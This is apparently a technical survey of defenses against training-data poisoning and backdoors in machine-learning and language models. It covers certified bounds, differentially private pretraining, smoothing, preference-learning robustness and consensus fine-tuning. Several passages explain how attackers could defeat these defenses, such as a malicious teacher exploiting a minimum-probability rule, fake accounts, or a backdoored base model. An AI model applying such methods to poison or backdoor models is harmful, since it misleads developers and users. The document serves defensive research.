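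However, each model would still have only 26 million parameters. Developers usually collect more text to train a larger model, which raises n along with N. For an answer that a model can learn only from the whole corpus, N/n is about one, and the conjecture implies that a defense can tolerate almost no poison. For example, if an obscure fact appears in three documents, a handful of false documents could outnumber them in a corpus of any size.

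Learning theory gives proven error bounds for targeted attacks, but they are averages over test inputs. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* presents a learner for the case where a perfect classifier exists. If an attacker changes a fraction ε of the training examples, the learner keeps the error to order εV, where V is the VC dimension. The learner also certifies, for all but a fraction of about εV of inputs, that changing roughly a fraction ε of the training examples would not alter its answer.

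When no classifier is perfect, a learner can do better by choosing its classifier at random. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* proves that the lowest error such a learner can guarantee exceeds the best classifier's error by about √(εV), ignoring logarithmic factors. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and V = 10,000, the excess is about 10 percentage points, compared with a total error of about 1% when a perfect classifier exists. The learner picks each classifier with a probability that falls exponentially with the classifier's error on the training data. The bound can hold even if the attacker sees the random numbers before choosing the poison.

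The square root can be explained with a coin-toss example. Suppose a learner sees many tosses of a biased coin and must predict one more, and the attacker knows how that toss will land. As the chance of heads rises from ½ − √ε to ½ + √ε, a good learner must go from nearly always predicting tails to nearly always predicting heads. That range contains about 1/√ε steps of size ε, so on at least one step the learner's chance of predicting heads changes by about √ε. An attacker who can alter a fraction ε of the tosses can cause that change. With V different coins, each makes up 1/V of the data, so an attacker who concentrates on one coin can alter a fraction εV of its tosses.

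In both papers, the target comes from the same distribution as the clean data, so inputs with a trigger that never occurs in clean data have probability zero. The error bounds therefore cover attempts to change the answer to an ordinary question, but not the typical backdoor.

### Privacy and random noise

The random choice of a classifier resembles a technique from differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set E of possible results,

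P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^α · P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ

The parameter α is usually written ε, but ε already denotes the contamination fraction here. δ now denotes a small allowance for failure. The set E can contain every model that responds to a particular trigger, so the guarantee covers backdoors even if the developer doesn't know the trigger.

Applying the inequality k times gives a guarantee for k poisoned examples, known as group privacy. If training without the poison would produce a bad model with probability q, then training with it does so with probability at most

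e^(kα) · q + δ(e^(kα) − 1)/(e^α − 1)

Both terms grow exponentially with k, so the guarantee quickly becomes useless.

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) pretrained a billion-parameter language model with differential privacy. At each step, they clipped every example's gradient and added random noise to the total, which makes any one example's remaining influence hard to distinguish from chance. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

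The model was designed to protect privacy, but the formula also gives a limit on poisoning. Even if q is zero, the bound is about 0.00004% for five poisoned sequences, 46% for 12 and more than 100% for 13, at which point it no longer limits anything. A typical document from the gibberish experiments would take up two or three sequences, so about five documents would be enough to make the guarantee meaningless. Even one could be enough, because the training mixture repeats some documents up to seven times and the guarantee counts each copy separately.

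Private training also made the model much less capable. It answered 11.2% of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with 39.8% for a similarly sized Gemma 3 model trained without privacy. Sinha and colleagues judge it about as useful overall as non-private models from about five years earlier. α would have to be about 0.008 for the guarantee to cover 250 sequences as well as it now covers one, which would require far more noise or much larger batches.

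Randomized smoothing instead adds noise to the training data. Levine and Feizi describe an early version that defends against wrong labels. In effect, it flips each training label at random with a fixed probability, trains a classifier, and takes the most common prediction over all possible flips. An attacker who changes a few labels barely alters the distribution of noisy datasets, so they can't change a prediction that wins by a large enough margin. For linear classifiers, a formula gives the winning prediction without training many models. The method certified at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 175 wrong labels, while the label version of Deep Partition Aggregation did so against more than twice as many.

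A version that adds noise to the training images requires training many classifiers, each on a noisy copy of the whole dataset. Its certificates hold only when the total distortion over all images stays within a bound. On 13,007 handwritten digits, the largest certificate allowed a distortion equivalent to two pixels across the dataset, so it guarantees almost nothing against an attacker who inserts whole images.

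### Following the training itself

Voting, privacy and smoothing all require the developer to change how they train or use a model. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to analyse ordinary training instead, and *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extended it. The method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. At each training step, it calculates the most that permitted poison could raise or lower each entry of the gradient and widens the limits accordingly. If every model within the final limits gives the same answer to an input, no permitted attack can change that answer.

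This typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but the limits are loose. The method treats each parameter as if the attacker had chosen the poison for it, although the worst examples for one parameter are unlikely to be the worst for all the others. The resulting overestimate builds up with each training step. In a test with wrong labels on handwritten digits, the method took a few seconds, while Deep Partition Aggregation with 3,000 models took about 20 hours. Deep Partition Aggregation gave the stronger guarantee in every case tested.

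The method works better when most of a network is fixed. Sosnin and colleagues took a small image network with two convolutional layers and fine-tuned only its last layer to recognize abnormal retinal scans. Half of each batch of 6,000 images came from a source that might be poisoned. It took about 600 wrong labels per batch (10%) to bring the certified accuracy down to the network's accuracy before fine-tuning.

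Backdoors were harder to rule out because the certificate must also account for the trigger. Even with no poisoned training data, letting an attacker change each pixel by 0.009 at test time reduced certified accuracy to below 50%. Part of the difficulty is that small changes to an image can also fool a network trained on clean data, which protecting the training data cannot fix.

An exact calculation would remove the looseness. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) wrote the choice of poison, every training step and the final test as one optimization problem, whose solution is the worst possible attack. They applied it to models with a single linear layer, trained on 80 to 320 examples. On a dataset of 100 examples, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker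 flipped five labels or fewer.

With six or more flips, the solver still produced a valid limit on the damage. Earlier, looser methods certified 0% accuracy on all the datasets in that study, so the exact approach is an improvement for tiny models. But the optimization problem needs a separate copy of the model's parameters for every training step. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 124,000 steps, that would be about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ variables before counting the data.

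## Where is robust estimation a better fit?

Many developers take a finished large model, leave its parameters fixed, and train a small classifier on its representations. This suits robust statistics much better than full training. Ignoring constants, Sever needs about d/ε examples, where d is the dimension and ε is the contaminated fraction of the data. If an encoder turns each text into 384 numbers, that is 38,400 examples at 1% contamination, compared with over a trillion for training 13 billion parameters.

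Frozen features also leave an attacker fewer unused directions than the film-review classifier did. With 384 features, the same 25,000 reviews could vary in every direction, though clean texts may vary very little in some of them.

### Classifying from a handful of examples

Some developers have only a few labelled examples per class, too few to estimate a covariance even in 384 dimensions. Wang, Zou and Jia (2024), in *FCert*, avoid the problem by working with distances, which are single numbers. To classify an input, their method does the following:

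1. Measure the distance from the input's representation to that of each labelled example.
2. Within each class, discard equally many of the largest and smallest distances.
3. Average the remaining distances in each class.
4. Choose the class with the smallest average.

Suppose each class has five examples and the method discards the two smallest and two largest distances, leaving the median. The distances to the correct class are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and those to the nearest rival are 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9. An attacker who replaces two examples in each class can raise the correct class's median to at most 1.2 and lower the rival's to no less than 1.5. The predicted class therefore stays the same even though 40% of the data is poisoned. An attacker who replaces three examples in one class controls that class's median completely.

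The same calculation gives a pointwise certificate for any input, and Wang and colleagues prove that no larger certificate is possible without further assumptions. They tested FCert on text and on three image datasets, using representations from OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2 for the images. Without an attack, FCert was as accurate as standard few-shot methods. It also gave stronger guarantees than Deep Partition Aggregation, which has to divide an already tiny dataset into shards.

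Like the vote-based certificates, FCert's certificate covers targeted attacks and triggers that an attacker plants through the labelled examples. But the proof assumes that the attacker can't alter the pretrained model. If someone has poisoned that model so that every image with a certain mark gets the representation of a cat, FCert will label those images "cat" and may certify that label. FCert also chooses among fixed classes, so it doesn't protect generated text.

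### Learning from human preferences

Preference training uses comparisons in which a person sees two answers to a prompt and marks the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a hidden reward r and assumes that the person prefers answer a₁ to a₀ with probability

σ(r(a₁) − r(a₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a reward model to predict these choices. The developer then trains the language model to give answers with high predicted rewards while staying close to its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and uses

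β log(π(a)/π_ref(a))

as the reward. Here π(a) and π_ref(a) are the probabilities that the current and the starting model give to answer a, and β sets how strongly training holds the model near its start. DPO adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

Since the developer wants to know what people generally prefer, the share of wrong labels is a sensible measure of the threat. Random errors have to be common to do much damage. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) measured the average gap between reward models' scores for preferred and rejected answers. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the gap for a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion required 33%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.843 on a standard benchmark after training on clean labels and 0.757 when half the labels were random.

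If the developer knows the rate p at which labels flip, they can correct for it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the usual loss on each comparison with

[(1 − p) · loss as labelled − p · loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2p)

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss on the correct label. The correction makes training noisier, so it needs about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as much data, or 25 times as much at a flip rate p of 40%. When 40% of labels in a film-review task were flipped at random, GPT-2-large reached an average reward of 0.99 with the corrected loss, the same as with clean labels, and 0.88 with ordinary DPO. On real dialogue data with an assumed flip rate of 10%, the corrected loss improved Llama-2-7B's win rate over its starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO.

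An attacker wouldn't flip labels at random. The newer *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) only partly addresses this. It lets the flip rate vary between comparisons, but the flips must still follow a pattern that its model can learn.

### Preference labels chosen by an attacker

Most theorems about deliberate corruption assume the reward is linear, r(a) = θ·φ(a), where φ(a) is a fixed vector of features. Learning from comparisons then becomes logistic regression on the feature differences φ(a₁) − φ(a₀).

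*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can inspect the data and change both the answers and the labels in a fraction ε of the comparisons. The method robustly estimates the covariance of the feature differences, whitens the data and runs a filter. It then alternates between fitting the reward and dropping the comparisons that fit worst. Finally, it passes the reward to an existing robust reinforcement-learning algorithm.

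Mandal and colleagues bound how much reward the resulting model loses compared with the best possible one. If the clean feature differences vary by at least ξ in every direction, the bound is roughly proportional to ε/ξ, where ε is the contaminated fraction of the data. Under weaker assumptions about what the data cover, it scales with √ε or ε^(1/4). The first theorem requires ξ to be at least 5ε, which is hard to satisfy with many features. If feature vectors have length at most 1, then with 384 features ξ can't exceed about 0.01, so the theorem covers at most 0.2% contamination. They tested their methods only in a simulated grid world and leave language models to future work.

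When an attacker can change only the labels, the filter may be unnecessary. A flipped label changes an example's gradient by no more than the length of its feature difference, so bounded features limit the damage. In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) prove error bounds of order √ε in general and ε/ξ with full coverage. When no noise is added for privacy, their algorithm is ordinary logistic regression. They also report that the original proof by Mandal and colleagues wrongly omitted a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

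With full coverage, the theorem by Zhou and colleagues bounds the error in θ, and therefore in the reward of any answer, including one with a trigger. Average-loss guarantees lack this protection against backdoors. However, the bound can be too loose to be useful. With 384 features and rewards between −1 and 1, 1% flipped labels contribute about 20 to the bound, ignoring constants, although the largest possible loss of reward is 2. With 160,000 comparisons, sampling error contributes another 8, even if every label is correct.

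*Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2025) drops the assumption of linear rewards and improves an earlier bound from order √ε to order ε. But it uses Huber's model, in which each label is independently corrupted with probability ε. At ε = 1%, this shifts each preference probability by at most one percentage point. An attacker who can choose which labels to flip could reverse every label on a topic that makes up 1% of the data. The root-mean-square error would then be about √0.01, or ten percentage points, all of it on that topic.

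| Work | What the attacker changes | Error caused by poison |
|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Random labels, at a known rate | None with enough data |
| Weng and colleagues | Labels, each with probability ε | ε |
| Zhou and colleagues | Any fraction ε of labels | √ε, or ε/ξ with full coverage |
| Mandal and colleagues | Any fraction ε of comparisons | ε^(1/4) or √ε, or about ε/ξ with full coverage |

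In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) built a defence against label flips chosen by an attacker. In DPO with fixed features, flipping a label changes that example's gradient by exactly β times its feature difference, whatever the current parameters. The developer can therefore calculate before training which flips would do the most harm. Their method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons with the largest potential effect without trying to identify which labels are false. K must be at least the number of flips.

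A test of Trim-K used 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 384 features and 30% of the labels flipped, and measured how far the resulting model diverged from one trained on clean labels. When the attacker flipped the most influential comparisons, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack that steered the model towards a chosen target, it reduced the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118. In that comparison, the models trained with and without Trim-K both used a penalty that kept the parameters near their starting values. When fewer labels were flipped, Trim-K could do more harm than the attack.

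The theorem doesn't prove that trimming beats ordinary DPO. Flipping K labels can move the untrimmed average gradient by at most the sum of the K largest effects, divided by the number of comparisons. The explicit bound for Trim-K contains that same term, plus others for the clean data that trimming discards and the flipped labels it misses.

All these bounds on lost reward are averages over prompts, so a model can meet them and still answer a rare prompt badly. Most also assume fixed, clean features, but developers usually train the whole language model. The vote-based certificates in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* avoid that assumption, but they were much weaker for DPO than for supervised fine-tuning.

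### When whole contributors are good or bad

A contributor who sends one poisoned example has probably sent more. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, use the example of a phone company that learns from its users' typing which word people mean by a misspelling. Each user supplies a batch of k samples. A fraction ε of users may send anything, while the others draw their samples from distributions within a distance η of the true one. The best achievable error is of order

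η + ε/√k

Without grouping, the ε term would not shrink with k.

Suppose 10,000 people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and the true share of "yes" is 50%. If 100 malicious people always answer "yes", the overall share rises to 50.5%. Someone who sees only the pooled answers can't distinguish this from an honest population with slightly more "yes" answers. The attack is obvious when the answers are grouped by person, because an honest person's share is rarely more than 10 or 15 points from 50%. To avoid detection, each malicious person might answer "yes" 60 times out of 100. That moves the overall share by only 0.1 points, which matches ε/√k = 0.01/10, where ε is the fraction of people who are malicious and k is the number of answers per person.

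Real contributors differ, and collecting more samples from each one doesn't shrink the η term. Grouping therefore helps most with simple tasks that honest people do in much the same way.

The first algorithm by Qiao and Valiant takes time exponential in the number of possible values, and its proof requires ε to be below 1/900. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) gives a polynomial-time method with a slightly larger error. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) gives another estimator, which needs about n/ε² batches for n possible values. That is feasible for a handful of labels, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens with ε = 0.1% would need about 100 billion batches, which is more than the number of people in the world.

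Preference data often come from identifiable annotators, so it is natural to group them by annotator. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) fits a separate linear reward to each annotator's comparisons and combines the fitted parameters with a median. It proves that an annotator's maximum gain from lying shrinks as the data grow. This limits one person's incentive to lie but doesn't bound the damage from a coordinated group.

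Grouping requires a record of who supplied each example, which the developer must preserve when merging or rewriting datasets. It also requires identities that are hard to fake. In the theory, ε is the fraction of contributors who are malicious, so an attacker who opens 10,000 accounts beside 10,000 honest ones controls half of the contributors. If each fake account sends only a few samples, k is also small and the fake accounts are harder to distinguish from honest ones. Such an attack is expensive if contributors need contracts or verified payments, but not if accounts are free.

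Even with perfect records, the guarantee limits only the total error over the whole distribution, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor with a rare trigger.

### Agreement among several teachers

In July 2026, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, applied a similar idea to fine-tuning. They assume that the developer buys datasets for the same task from several sources and knows which examples came from which. A bad source may poison every example it supplies. The useful skill must have the support of more sources than any one unwanted behaviour has. Their method has three steps:

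1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model, called a teacher, on each source's data.
2. Generate new answers to all the prompts, using a rule that favours next tokens the teachers agree on.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on those answers.

The simplest rule scores each token by the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, then rescales the scores to add up to 1. A second rule changes the base model's probability for a token only if all the teachers moved it in the same direction, and it applies the smallest of their changes.

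In one test, two teachers learned to end answers with a joke, but each also learned to open with a different unwanted word. The student ended 94% of 320 answers with a joke and never used either word. In another test, all four teachers learned to classify users' requests, and up to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. The student classified 86% to 88% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the base model, and gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5% of its medical answers.

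The evidence for consensus is experimental. Narang and colleagues do prove a lemma, but it is about an alternative method that penalizes a model for differing from the teachers. They show that this penalty averages the teachers, so part of one bad teacher's influence survives.

The second rule's definition does imply a limit on the influence of dishonest teachers. If at least one teacher is honest, every token's score lies between the base model's probability and that teacher's, whatever the others do. If the base model and the honest teacher each give a harmful token a probability of at most one in a million, and their distributions overlap by at least half, the token's probability after rescaling is at most two in a million. This limit applies to the answers generated in step 2, but not to the student's behaviour after training on them.

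The simplest rule has no such protection. A malicious teacher could give the harmful token a probability of 0.999999 and divide the remaining millionth among all other tokens. If the honest teacher gives the harmful token a probability of one in a million, the token's score is one millionth, and the other tokens' scores add up to at most one millionth. Rescaling then raises the harmful token's probability to at least 50%. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested sources that adapt their data to a known rule.

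Requiring unanimity also lets one source block a useful skill. When one of four teachers had not learned to add a joke, the simplest unanimity rule produced no jokes in 128 answers. Scoring each token by the third-highest of the four probabilities restored the joke in 104 of them. In the medical test, however, accepting the support of three teachers let harmful advice through. Of 80 answers, 1 was bad with one bad teacher, 13 with two and 36 with three.

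These tests used behaviours that appear without a trigger, and the medical teachers within each group trained on the same data with different random seeds. It is still unknown whether independently collected datasets differ enough in their flaws. An attacker can create false agreement by posing as several suppliers or by poisoning a single web page that several honest suppliers copy. A backdoor already in the base model would reach every teacher and the student.
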